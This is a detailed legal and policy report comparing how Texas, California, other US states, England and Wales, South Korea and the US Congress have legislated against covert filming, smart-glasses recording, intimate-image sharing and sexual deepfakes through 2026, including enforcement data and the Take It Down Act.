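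The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman's ruling in October 2023 and issued a revised opinion in January 2024. Judge Willett dismissed the claim that the law was too vague because the photographers faced no credible threat of prosecution. He accepted that the law had discouraged them from taking pictures, which was enough for the court to consider their free-speech claim, but he then rejected that claim.

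Keller had applied strict scrutiny, but Willett applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test. In the first version of his opinion, which The Dallas Express quoted, he wrote that recording from the sky "is simply not the same thing as expressing one's views" and that drones have "singular potential" to help people invade others' privacy. Naming the tool helped the state in court because Willett could treat the law as a limit on one unusual vantage point, while the statute Keller struck down had covered every camera in Texas.

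The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 7 October 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Press Photographers Association v. Higgins* (2024). The photographers' supporters still object to the exceptions, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called a "grab bag of favored speakers". Willett left journalists free to raise a constitutional defence if Texas prosecutes them, so his ruling does not settle whether the state could punish someone for photographing a flood.

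### Smart glasses and California's SB 1130

Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but contain microphones, usually a camera and often an AI assistant. Meta's Ray-Ban model appeared in 2021, and people bought more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). A small white light on the frame flashes when the wearer takes a photo or video. In second-generation models, the camera shuts off if it detects that the light is blocked (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*).

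California already punished some secret recording with such a device. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026) cites two offences. One is recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. The other, in a later paragraph of section 647(j), is using a "concealed" camera to secretly film an identifiable person who may be undressed, in a private area. The offender must be filming to view the person's body or underwear and must intend to invade their privacy.

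Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, described a case that tests this wording. Partway through a Brazilian wax, a woman noticed that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that they were not recording, but the client could not check. If they had been recording, the technician could have argued that a camera worn on her face was not concealed. The first paragraph of section 647(j) does not require concealment and has named electronic devices since 2019. But its drafters were thinking of someone looking into a room from outside, and this technician was in the room at the client's invitation. A prosecutor would then have had two doubtful charges, and a third only if the glasses had also recorded a conversation.

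Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130 on 17 February 2026. The bill would have made it a misdemeanour to use a wearable device to make a sound or video recording of anyone without explicit consent in any part of a business where that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The maximum penalty was a year in jail and a fine of $1,500. Prosecutors would not have had to prove concealment, undress or any intent to invade privacy.

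He would still have had to prove that the glasses were recording, which the woman at the salon could not find out. Reyes addressed this with a rule for sellers. Starting in 2028, the bill would have barred companies from selling a wearable recording device in California without a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough for a reasonable person nearby to notice. It would also have banned the sale of technology for disabling indicators and made it a crime to disable one.

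Much of the conduct that prompted the bill would have stayed lawful, and the people filmed would have gained little beyond a more noticeable recording light. The committee's analysts mentioned influencers who film their attempts to pick up women on beaches and in nightlife districts. A labour federation complained about food reviewers who secretly film restaurant workers, in one case for a video with 2 million views. A beach is not a place of business under the bill's definition, and few courts would find a reasonable expectation of privacy at a restaurant counter.

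A coalition of business groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that the bill was too broad. Its definition covered anything worn on the body that could record or transmit data to another device, which would include the wireless headsets that waiters use to talk to the kitchen. The coalition also gave the example of a patient who films a card game in a doctor's waiting room and catches a stranger in the background. Because the bill did not define "operate", the groups feared that a prosecutor could charge a device's manufacturer for what a customer recorded.

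Newsom vetoed SB 1130 on 30 September 2026. He accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but he thought the bill's definition could include smartwatches and other everyday devices. He also pointed out that California already bans recording people without consent where they reasonably expect privacy.

Newsom's first objection is the stronger one, because SB 1130 would have required an indicator on any watch that can record sound. His second does not address the doubt about "concealed". He had also signed the 2019 drone amendment, which duplicated existing law more completely than SB 1130 would have but imposed no new duty on anyone.

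### Other smart-glasses proposals

Legislators elsewhere have drafted similar rules. *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026) described House Bill (HB) 2603, which state representative Joe Ciresi introduced in Pennsylvania. Louisiana enacted a narrower law in 2026. In South Korea, Representative Lee Ju-hee introduced two bills in the last full week of November. *New bills target stealth recording with AI glasses* (Jung, 2026) reported on them about two weeks before Samsung planned to release its own smart glasses on 10 December.

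| Place | Recording that was already a crime | What the new rule adds | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Recording a private conversation without everyone's consent; secretly filming an undressed person in private for sexual purposes | Wearers need permission to record anyone; no sales without a visible indicator; written notice of the rules to buyers | Before a House committee, June 2026 |
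| Louisiana | Secretly recording a conversation between other people | Wearers must tell the people they are talking to that they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions | Enacted, 2026 |
| South Korea | Filming a person's body in a sexual way without consent | Makers and importers must fit an indicator that resists disabling; wearers must signal that they are filming; no sales of disabling tools | Introduced, November 2026 |

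Pennsylvania's consent rule is the broadest of these. A man filming a parade through his glasses would need permission from everyone in the picture, while someone filming beside him with a phone would not. There are few exceptions, such as one for police in a criminal investigation. A court might well strike down the rule for overbreadth. In October, according to Sataua, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require an indicator and ban the use of biometric data to identify anyone other than the device's users.

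Louisiana's law fills a small gap. Most American states, including Louisiana, let people secretly record conversations they take part in.

Lee and her colleagues argue that existing Korean rules apply only once someone distributes the footage, and that the data protection law covers only those who film for business. That understates the law on sexual filming, but it fairly describes how the law treats someone who privately films a clothed stranger. The indicator rule would change little for Samsung, whose glasses already have a blinking light and do not record when nobody is wearing them. It would matter more for cheaper products, some of which reportedly have no light. Companies that broke the rules would face administrative fines of up to 30 million won, about $22,300.

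British members of Parliament debated smart glasses in Westminster Hall on 4 November, without a bill before them. Opening the debate, the Liberal Democrat Anna Sabine described women who wake up after a night out to find that videos of them, secretly filmed by men wearing smart glasses, have gone viral. In England it is generally not a crime to film a clothed adult in the street, whatever the device, so this gap in the law has existed since the first portable cameras. Sabine acknowledged that covert filming is not new but argued, according to Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026), that the glasses make it easier to do and harder to detect or challenge. She was also wary of banning them only in places such as swimming pools, as parts of Australia have done, because this would give women the message that they are safe only in certain places.

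### Detection and proof

Ambrose (2026) argues against new device rules in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Every US state has laws on recording conversations, and many date from the 1960s. Critics raised similar fears about smartphones, and about cameras before them. A determined voyeur can already stream from a phone, which has no warning light. Institutions can also set their own rules, as New York's courts did when they barred visitors from wearing smart glasses.

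This argument is persuasive about which acts should be crimes. A secret film of someone undressing does the same harm whether the camera is in a phone or a pair of glasses, and one offence can cover both. But laws on recording conversations do not help someone whom a stranger films in silence, and enforcing any recording offence depends on somebody noticing the recording. Glas was caught because his victim saw a flash and turned round, and Robertson because a passenger saw the picture on his phone. Smart glasses need no flash or visible screen, and the wearer can aim the camera by looking at someone.

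The advocates base their case for a mandatory light on this difference, but the light can be disabled. According to Consumer Reports, people have offered to disable the one on Meta's glasses for as little as $60, and Sabine told Parliament about shops that remove it. Making it an offence to disable the light would help, because investigators could prove the offence by examining the glasses, even if the wearer had deleted the footage or they couldn't unlock his phone.

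The two sides are also closest on this part of the proposals. Ambrose compared tools that defeat the light to radar jammers and to licence-plate covers that hide a car from toll cameras, and suggested that policymakers target them in the same way. The coalition led by TechNet did not object to liability for people who make, sell or use such tools, but it wanted the law to require knowledge. Newsom vetoed SB 1130, including its ban on these tools.

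## Intimate image offences in England and Wales, 2003 to 2026

The UK Parliament makes the criminal law of England and Wales, and no court can strike down its Acts. Its drafters therefore had little reason to fear a ruling like the one that ended the Texas ban on sexually motivated photography, but they still wrote narrow offences. Between 2003 and 2026 Parliament passed eight Acts dealing with intimate images, which are pictures of a person nude, partly nude or in a sexual or similarly private act. Nearly every Act left out something that a later one had to add.

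| Royal assent | In force | New offence | What prompted it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | May 2004 | Voyeurism: watching or recording a private act | A general rewriting of sexual offences | Pictures taken up clothing in public |
| February 2015 | April 2015 | Sharing a private sexual image to cause distress | "Revenge porn" by former partners | Threats, fakes, other motives |
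| February 2019 | April 2019 | Upskirting | A victim's campaign | Pictures taken down a blouse |
| April 2021 | June 2021 | Threatening to share | A charity's campaign | Threats made without intent to distress |
| April 2022 | June 2022 | Recording someone breastfeeding | Complaints from mothers photographed in public | Other pictures of breasts |
| October 2023 | January 2024 | Cyberflashing; sharing any intimate image, real or fake, without consent | Two Law Commission reports | Making a fake without sharing it |
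| June 2025 | 6 February 2026 | Creating or requesting a fake of an adult | The spread of deepfakes | Taking real pictures for other motives |
| 29 April 2026 | No date set by summer 2026 | Taking an intimate image without consent; copying one shared temporarily | The rest of the 2022 report; disappearing messages | Degrading pictures that are not intimate |

None of these image offences specifies a type of camera or phone. The gaps came from which acts the offences covered (recording, sharing, threatening, creating), which motives they covered and how they defined an image.

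### Five offences and two motives

The voyeurism offence of 2003 covers recording a person, without their consent, doing a private act so that somebody can look at the image for sexual gratification. The victim must be in a place where a person would reasonably expect privacy. A woman standing on a train is not doing a private act, so the offence did not cover upskirting, for much the same reason as the Massachusetts law in *Robertson*.

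Parliament made upskirting a specific offence in 2019, after a campaign by Gina Martin, whom a man had photographed up her skirt at a London music festival in 2017. The new offence covered pictures of the genitals or buttocks beneath clothing, but not the breasts, so photographing down a woman's blouse was still not an intimate image offence.

*Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, written by Jones for the domestic abuse charity Refuge, reports that before the 2015 offence, victims had relied on laws against harassment and malicious communications, which often did not fit. The new offence required prosecutors to prove that the offender shared a private sexual image intending to distress the person in it. The Act excluded pictures that became private and sexual only because someone had altered them. Unlike the omission of aircraft in *McBoyle*, this exclusion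 was deliberate, and the drafters chose it two years before anyone used the word "deepfake".

Refuge then campaigned about abusers who threatened to share pictures, often to control a partner, while the police took no action. Parliament extended the 2015 offence to threats in 2021, and made it an offence to record someone breastfeeding in 2022. The Ministry of Justice had already asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review the whole field. Parliament made both changes during that review, which started in 2019 and reported in July 2022. Acting before the review finished was reasonable in the case of threats, because victims gained an offence more than two and a half years before the general reform of sharing took effect.

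### The Law Commission's base offence

The summary of the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) called the result a "patchwork" and mainly criticised how it treated motive. Each of the five offences required an intent either to obtain sexual gratification or to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, but which of these motives counted depended on the offence. For example, sharing a picture for sexual gratification was not a crime, even though taking one for that reason could be.

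A man who shared a former girlfriend's nude picture in a group chat as a joke, or sold it, had therefore committed none of these offences. The requirement also made prosecution harder when the suspect probably did have a criminal motive. If he admitted sharing the picture but said he had not meant to upset anyone, the prosecutor had to prove his intent.

The second criticism was that the offences covered some pictures but not others that were just as harmful. Upskirting was a crime, but "downblousing", taking a picture down a woman's top, often was not. Sharing a sexual deepfake fell outside the law even if the sender meant to cause distress. Victims of voyeurism and upskirting had automatic anonymity, but victims of the sharing offence did not. Installing a hidden camera to watch a private act was a separate offence, but installing one to record it was not.

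The Commission proposed a base offence and more serious offences built on it. A person would commit the base offence, whatever their motive, by intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image of someone who did not consent, without reasonably believing that the person had consented. The maximum sentence would be six months in prison, rising to two or three years if the offender acted for sexual gratification or to cause humiliation, alarm or distress. Threatening to share an intimate image would also carry a maximum of two or three years, whether or not the image existed. Installing equipment to take intimate images would be an offence too. More than 300 respondents to the Commission's consultation supported an offence that did not depend on motive.

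An offence without a motive requirement needs another way to exclude ordinary photography. Texas had relied on sexual motive alone, and its statute was struck down. The Law Commission relied on the definition of an intimate image. Its project page, *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, defines an intimate image as one that is sexual, nude, partially nude or of toileting, and excludes what people ordinarily see on a public street. Pictures of the swimmers in the Texas case or of a celebrity on the pavement would not normally qualify. The definition depends on what the picture shows, not on what the person was wearing or doing, which avoids the argument over whether a passenger in a skirt "is" partially nude.

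The Commission added exceptions for family snapshots of young children and for their medical care, and a defence of reasonable excuse, which would cover evidence of a crime or a picture whose publication was in the public interest. The accused would have to prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities, which is a real drawback because the burden would fall even on a journalist with a good reason for publishing.

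The proposal was broad, but "take or share" does not cover a man who uses software to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it. The Commission knew about such software. Its summary mentioned a website for virtually stripping photographs of women that had received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. An offence defined by conduct can remain applicable as cameras and apps change and still miss a new harm if that harm comes from an act the offence does not name.

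### What Parliament adopted

The government accepted the recommendations in November 2022, and Parliament enacted them in two main instalments. The Online Safety Act 2023 dealt with sharing. As the Crown Prosecution Service and Jones describe, it replaced the 2015 offence with a base offence, two more serious offences and an offence of threatening to share. The new wording covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" the victim, which includes deepfakes. The Act also made cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals) an offence, as the Commission had recommended in a separate report in 2021.

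The part about taking pictures took much longer. The previous government included it in a bill that fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. In April 2025, the Conservative Matt Vickers told the committee examining a later bill that many people would be surprised to learn that no single offence covered intimate image abuse (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate*, 2025). That bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

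Its offence of taking intimate images follows the proposal closely. Subsection (1) is the base offence, almost in the Commission's words, and subsections (2) and (3) add the two motives, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The defence of reasonable excuse and the exceptions for family pictures and medical care are also the same. The offence of installing equipment is slightly wider than the one proposed because it also covers adapting, preparing or maintaining equipment. An exception for public places applies only if the person photographed was in an intimate state voluntarily and had no reasonable expectation of privacy. It would protect someone who photographs a streaker at a football match but not someone who photographs up a skirt.

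Parliament therefore adopted nearly all the substance of the Commission's proposal, but not its simple structure. The Commission had wanted one base offence to cover both taking and sharing. England and Wales will instead have separate offences of taking, sharing, creating, requesting and copying. The 2022 breastfeeding offence also remains, with its original list of motives.

Some additions went beyond the proposal because people had noticed new harms. The 2025 Act made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The 2026 copying offence protects people who let someone see an intimate picture briefly, in a disappearing message or on a video call, if the viewer then saves it. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) argued for the government that these victims suffer much the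 same harm as people photographed without consent.

The copying offence names no product, but it closely fits one kind of software. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes it as a response to apps such as Snapchat. It applies only if the recipient can view the picture "for a limited time, but cannot send it to another person". If an app let the recipient forward the picture once before it vanished, its users would arguably fall outside the offence. An offence shaped by a particular technology may therefore become outdated as quickly as one that names it.

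Three years after enacting a broad offence of sharing intimate images, Parliament also added a specific offence of sharing a photograph of someone with semen on or beside it. The person in such a photograph may be fully clothed, so the broad offence may not apply.

### The wait for commencement and the Grok episode

The upskirting, threat and breastfeeding offences each took effect about two months after royal assent. Parliament let ministers decide when the offence of creating fakes would take effect.

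The House of Lords agreed an amendment on intimate image offences to the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 5 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, and the bill received royal assent on 19 June. From August, ministers brought other parts of the Act into force through four sets of regulations. In November a member of the Lords asked when the deepfake provisions would follow. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, answered that the government would start them "at an appropriate time", taking into account any impact on the criminal justice system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025).

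In January 2026 reports emerged that people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to generate and circulate undressed images of real people. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, initially assessed that such images could amount to intimate image abuse under existing law. On 15 January another justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, whose single operative sentence brought the offences into force on 6 February. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), credits the Grok controversy with prompting the regulations, after critics had accused the government of delaying.

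The wait for the offences had lasted more than seven and a half months. Ministers' concern about the courts had some basis, since police and prosecutors need guidance on a new crime. But these are summary offences, which only magistrates try, and the authorities needed just 22 days once the minister had signed the regulations. The government may have been preparing for an early start anyway, though nothing it said in November suggested that.

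The delay had a permanent effect because the legality principle bars retroactive criminal liability. Someone who made a fake with Grok in the first days of January and kept it to themselves cannot be guilty of creating it, although Parliament had voted the previous summer to make that a crime. Users who shared the pictures could be guilty of sharing them, because that offence had been in force for two years. The gap was therefore narrower than the public outcry suggested, and most of it was due to ministers' delay, not to the wording of the law.

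Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, also promised to make creation a "priority offence", which requires online services to take proactive steps against such content. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made that change, which took effect on 29 June 2026.

The same problem then arose with the offences of taking and copying intimate images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April, but that summer the government's legislation website still listed no start date for these offences. According to Powell's *MOJ circular*, the Ministry of Justice announced the start of four other sections of the Act in November, but not the section containing these offences. If ministers have not acted since, a man who photographs down a stranger's blouse and shows nobody still commits no intimate image offence, more than four years after the Law Commission pointed out the gap. Prosecutors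 could try charging him with an older crime, such as outraging public decency.

Staggered commencement has also left prosecutors with more time to charge someone for making a fake nude than for sharing a real one without a proven motive. They must normally bring a summary charge within six months of the offence, which is too early for a victim who discovers a picture a year later. In March 2025 Davies-Jones announced an amendment to fix this for fakes, according to Parallel Parliament. For those offences, prosecutors now have six months from when they receive sufficient evidence, up to three years after the offence. The 2026 Act extends the same rule to the base offence of sharing, but that provision was also waiting for a start date in the summer, and the ordinary six-month limit applies until it has one.

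### Few charges under any of the offences

Between April 2015 and December 2021, police recorded at least 28,201 reports of people sharing private sexual images without consent, according to the Law Commission. The 2023 reform brought many more offences into the statistics. In the year to March 2025, police recorded around 13,000 offences of cyberflashing and of sharing or threatening to share intimate images, according to official figures cited in End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025).

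Few recorded intimate image offences led to a charge or summons. Jones obtained outcome data from 25 of the 43 police forces, not including London's Metropolitan Police. Between July 2021 and February 2026, these forces recorded 21,905 offences and charged or summonsed a suspect in 1,047 of them, or 4.8%.

| Year to June | Offences recorded | Charges or summonses | Charge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
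| 2022 | 4,058 | 236 | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 5,151 | 233 | 4.5% |

The second row covers the first full July-to-June year under the new sharing offences. The number of charges was almost the same as three years earlier, even though removing the need to prove a motive should have made cases easier to bring. The reform may have helped with some cases while the police became less able to investigate the rest, and some recent cases were probably still open when the forces replied. But nothing in the figures suggests that the old fault element was the main obstacle.

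In 31% of closed cases, the police had identified a suspect but the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation. In another 25%, the victim supported the investigation but the case closed because of problems with the evidence. Refuge's staff described officers who were slow to seize a suspect's phone, or who gave him time to delete the pictures by inviting him to a voluntary interview. Charge rates ranged from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys to 10.4% in Cheshire, although the law is the same in both places. Some of that difference is due to small numbers, since Dyfed-Powys recorded only 112 offences.

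The effects of a legislative patch can be hard to measure, as with the 2021 offence of threatening to share intimate images. Only 11 police forces could separate threats from other offences. Their recorded cases rose by 344% between 2021–22 and 2024–25, but forces had no formal duty to record threats separately before 31 January 2024, so much of the increase may come from better recording. In eight forces, the charge rate for threats was 5.1% in the year to June 2025. Five years after Refuge won its campaign for the offence, the charity's specialist team said it had not supported any woman whose abuser was convicted of it.

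On 7 October 2026, the campaign group #NotYourPorn and two legal organisations filed a formal complaint about policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* puts the charge rate across 39 forces at 4.5% in 2025, with only 569 charges in 2025–26, and reports that rates in some forces had fallen since the 2023 reform. Campaigners calculated these figures, but they used police and Home Office data, and their results are close to Refuge's.

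One small sign of stronger enforcement after conviction is that courts made deprivation orders more often in 2024. These orders take away property that an offender used, such as a phone. According to Parallel Parliament, courts made 24 of them for sharing offences in the seven years from 2017 to 2023, and 17 in the first nine months of 2024.

### Car thieves, SIM farms and the next gap

Parliament also legislates tool by tool outside image offences. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet lists bans on electronic devices used in vehicle theft and on possessing or supplying "SIM farms" without a legitimate purpose. A SIM farm holds many phone SIM cards at once, which lets a fraudster send scam messages in bulk. The same Act targets software that generates fake nudes or child abuse images, and gives ministers a power over AI chatbots.

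These bans let the police act against someone who has the equipment before they can prove that he used it. They do not fill the kind of gap that upskirting exposed, because stealing a car was already theft and a scam text was already fraud. However, the law must distinguish a criminal's device from a locksmith's or a marketing company's, which is unnecessary when the offence is defined by the theft itself.

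On 2 December 2026 the government opened an eight-week call for evidence on further gaps in the law on images. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) covers ordinary photographs reposted with sexualised comments, AI-altered pictures shared with abuse, and smart-glasses footage posted to shame women. The pictures "do not necessarily need to be intimate in nature", so a new offence covering them could not rely on the definition that the Law Commission used to keep ordinary photography lawful.

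## Intimate images and deepfakes in the United States and South Korea

American states began punishing the sharing of intimate images more than ten years before England and Wales did. Because the First Amendment protects free speech, most states attached conditions that narrowed the offence. The resulting laws covered a former boyfriend who posts a real photograph, but not most deepfakes. South Korea instead amended its law on sexual crimes repeatedly, usually after a scandal.

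### Real pictures and bad motives

New Jersey was among the first states to act, with a 2003 statute that commentators usually date to 2004. It covers recording or disclosing pictures of a person's intimate parts if the offender knows "that he is not licensed or privileged to do so" (reprinted in New Jersey Legislature, *Assembly, No. 4174*, 2024). Prosecutors do not have to prove why the offender did it. Many other states require an intent to harm, humiliate or harass the victim, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Revenge Porn Laws in New Jersey*.

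California's 2013 law, SB 255, required that the offender intend to cause serious emotional distress and that the victim suffer it. It also applied only to the person who had taken the picture. Goldman, in *California's New Law Shows It's Not Easy To Regulate Revenge Porn*, pointed out that this left out selfies and people who redistributed someone else's recording. A man whose girlfriend had sent him a nude selfie could therefore post it after they broke up without committing this offence.

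The legislature fixed this within a year. The same senator introduced SB 1255 in February 2014, and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1255*. The new wording covered intimate images no matter who had taken them. Prosecutors also no longer had to prove that the offender intended to cause distress, only that the offender knew or should have known that sharing the image would cause it. Analysts for the California Assembly (2014) thought it "unlikely anyone would be incarcerated" for the offence, which was only a misdemeanour.

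California judges upheld the original law in *People v. Iniguez* (2016), which the California Senate Public Safety Committee (2024) quotes in its analysis of a later bill. They found it neither vague nor too broad because it required the offender to intend distress and covered only images that both people had agreed or understood would stay private. By the time of the ruling, the legislature had dropped the intent requirement but kept the requirement of an agreement or understanding about privacy.

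By 2023, 48 states had a law against sharing intimate images without consent. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims, said in The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* that there had been only three such laws ten years earlier, and that the new ones had greatly reduced the abuse. She may be right, but she gave no figures, and companies and regulators also acted against the abuse in the same years. Reddit, Twitter and Facebook banned such images in 2015, Google began removing them from search results on request, and federal regulators took action against the owners of several websites that specialised in them.

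Many of the 48 laws still apply only if the offender had a bad motive. *Automating Harm*, a policy paper by McRho (2026), a student at California State University, Sacramento, compares the statutes of all 50 states and finds that most rely on the offender's intent. Yet in the research she reviews, people who had shared intimate images mostly did it for status, amusement or gossip, and very few mentioned revenge. The English Law Commission criticised the offences it reviewed in 2022 on much the same grounds.

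### A fake picture under California's statute

In early 2024, pupils at a middle school in Beverly Hills allegedly used an AI app to put classmates' faces on nude bodies and shared the results. If an office worker did the same to an adult colleague, the laws on images of children would not apply, and California's offence, as amended in 2014, would treat the fake image very differently from a real one.

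| What prosecutors had to prove | Nude selfie posted by a former partner | AI fake of a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows an intimate body part of an identifiable person | Yes | Doubtful, because the face is hers but the body is not |
| Both people agreed or understood that it would stay private | Usually | No, because she did not know it existed |
| The sharer knew or should have known it would cause serious distress | Yes | Yes |
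| The victim suffered that distress | Yes | Yes |

The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office (2024) consulted its high-tech crime and appeals prosecutors and concluded that it could not prosecute such a case because of the first two rows. The first row is open to argument. A court might hold that a deepfake is an image of the person's body, just as a painted nude is an image of its sitter's body even if the painter guessed at most of it, but this is unlikely because courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. The second row is not open to argument, because a person cannot agree with someone to keep an image private if she does not know it exists.

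Adding "or digitally altered" to the statute would therefore not have been enough. The statute required an understanding that the image would stay private, and someone who makes a fake from a picture on social media has not broken such an understanding. The judges in *Iniguez* had relied on this requirement to uphold the law, so legislators who removed it for fakes needed another way to protect free speech.

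The prosecutors sponsored SB 926 to close the gap. For digitised images, its March 2024 draft dropped the requirement of a private understanding and instead required that the person sharing the image knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented. The Senate committee's analysts warned that the draft did not require the image to be believable, so it could cover a political parody that no viewer would think was real. They also worried about someone who shares a fake believing it is real. That concern seems weaker, because knowingly sharing what you think is a real nude of someone who has not consented is hardly innocent.

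Governor Newsom signed California's SB 926 on 19 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Crimes regarding the distribution of intimate images Act (SB 926)*. A 2019 act had already allowed victims of sexual deepfakes in California to sue, so the civil remedy came about five years before the criminal one.

### From Reddit to Congress

The first deepfakes appeared in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of actresses swapped in. Reddit banned the forum devoted to them in early 2018, and within a week someone had launched MrDeepfakes, which became one of the largest deepfake pornography websites. By 2019 the security company Deeptrace had counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were nonconsensual pornography.

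Virginia extended its offence that year to cover fakes made from a person's picture. It kept the requirement that the offender intend to coerce, harass or intimidate, so a man who shared a deepfake to amuse his friends could still argue that he had committed no crime. Most states waited longer. Indiana acted in 2024, after state representative Sharon Negele heard about a high school teacher whose students had circulated deepfakes of her. Negele was surprised to find that the students could not be prosecuted under existing law.

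It is hard to say how many states had a deepfake offence at any given time. The Markup listed ten in early 2024. One was California, where Los Angeles prosecutors said a few weeks later that they could not bring such a case. Another was Florida, which McRho, two years later, still places among the states that have not yet extended their laws to AI images. McRho read the statutes alone and acknowledges that her classification is partly subjective. Until a court decides, careful readers can disagree about whether a statute that mentions "altered" images also covers one that a program generated from scratch.

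Citron, an American law professor who had campaigned for laws against sharing intimate images, objected to this way of legislating in *Sexual Privacy* (2019). She argued that policymakers had dealt with hidden cameras, extortion and deepfakes "only in isolation" because they had no general idea of the wrong that connected them. She proposed that federal and state law should punish every kind of invasion of sexual privacy, and that some online platforms should lose their immunity from lawsuits over what their users post. Her proposal resembles the Law Commission's base offence but is broader. A statute that broad would have been harder to defend in an American court than in an English one, and nobody has enacted it.

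Congress took even longer than the states. Representative Jackie Speier introduced a bill against sharing intimate images in 2016, but it and later versions failed, partly because the American Civil Liberties Union and others thought they would punish protected speech. In 2022 Congress let victims sue in federal court for up to $150,000, but only over real images. The SHIELD Act, the main criminal bill of those years, did not cover deepfakes either, according to McRho. If it had passed, Congress would soon have had to amend it.

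### The federal offence

Senator Ted Cruz first introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024 (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about seven and a half years after the first deepfakes appeared. The Act makes "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

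The Act defines real and fake pictures separately, which avoids the trouble California had. For a real picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it. For a fake, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", they must show instead that a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. In both cases, the publisher must have intended or caused harm, and the picture must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a child.

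The realism test addresses the concern about parody, but it excludes crude fakes from the federal offence. A crude fake can still humiliate the woman it shows, even when everyone in an office recognises it as fake. The offence also excludes a convincing fake that its maker shows to nobody, because it covers only publishing. England and Wales have criminalised making such images since February 2026.

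The Act exempts a person who publishes an intimate picture "of himself or herself". According to McRho, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the victim-support organisation Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, warned that a man who filmed himself having sex with a woman might claim this exception when he posts the video. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, since it would exclude many of the cases the offence was written for, but the drafters could have removed the doubt with a few more words.

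A federal court in Ohio imposed the first sentence for the new crime on 8 September 2026, almost sixteen months after Trump signed the Act. James Strahler had pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, as well as to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. One woman told police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts from him in nine days, including threats of sexual assault, pictures of her undressing at home and AI-generated pictures of her having sex. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

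Given the two- and three-year limits, most of that sentence must reflect his other crimes. Prosecutors could have sent him to prison for a long time without the Take It Down Act. The Act also let them charge him with publishing the fakes, for which Ohio had no specific offence. Police had first arrested Strahler in January 2025, but under the legality principle the federal charge could cover only what he published after 19 May. He was free on bail at that point and, according to court records, went on harassing women.

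### Forty-eight hours

Section 3 of the Act also regulates platforms, defined as websites, apps and other online services that mainly host what their users post. Each must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image of themselves, real or fake, and must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave the platforms a year to prepare, so these duties began on 19 May 2026.

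The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally handles consumer protection, enforces these rules. A platform that breaks them risks civil fines of up to $53,088 per violation (National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). In the week before the start date, the agency sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others. On the start date, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them (FTC, 2026). In late September, it was still explaining to victims how to use the website (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Before the launch, experts questioned whether the agency had enough staff for the work and would make it a priority (CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*).

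Civil-liberties groups object that a platform with 48 hours to decide will often delete material before assessing the complaint. Franks, who wants strong laws against this abuse, shares much of their concern. She noted that Congress had copied the system used for copyright complaints but left out its safeguards against false or malicious requests. A group that disapproves of all explicit material could flood a website with complaints, and genuine ones could get lost among them. She also feared that the FTC, which has wide discretion, would enforce the rule selectively for political reasons, and that victims would believe removal within 48 hours was guaranteed.

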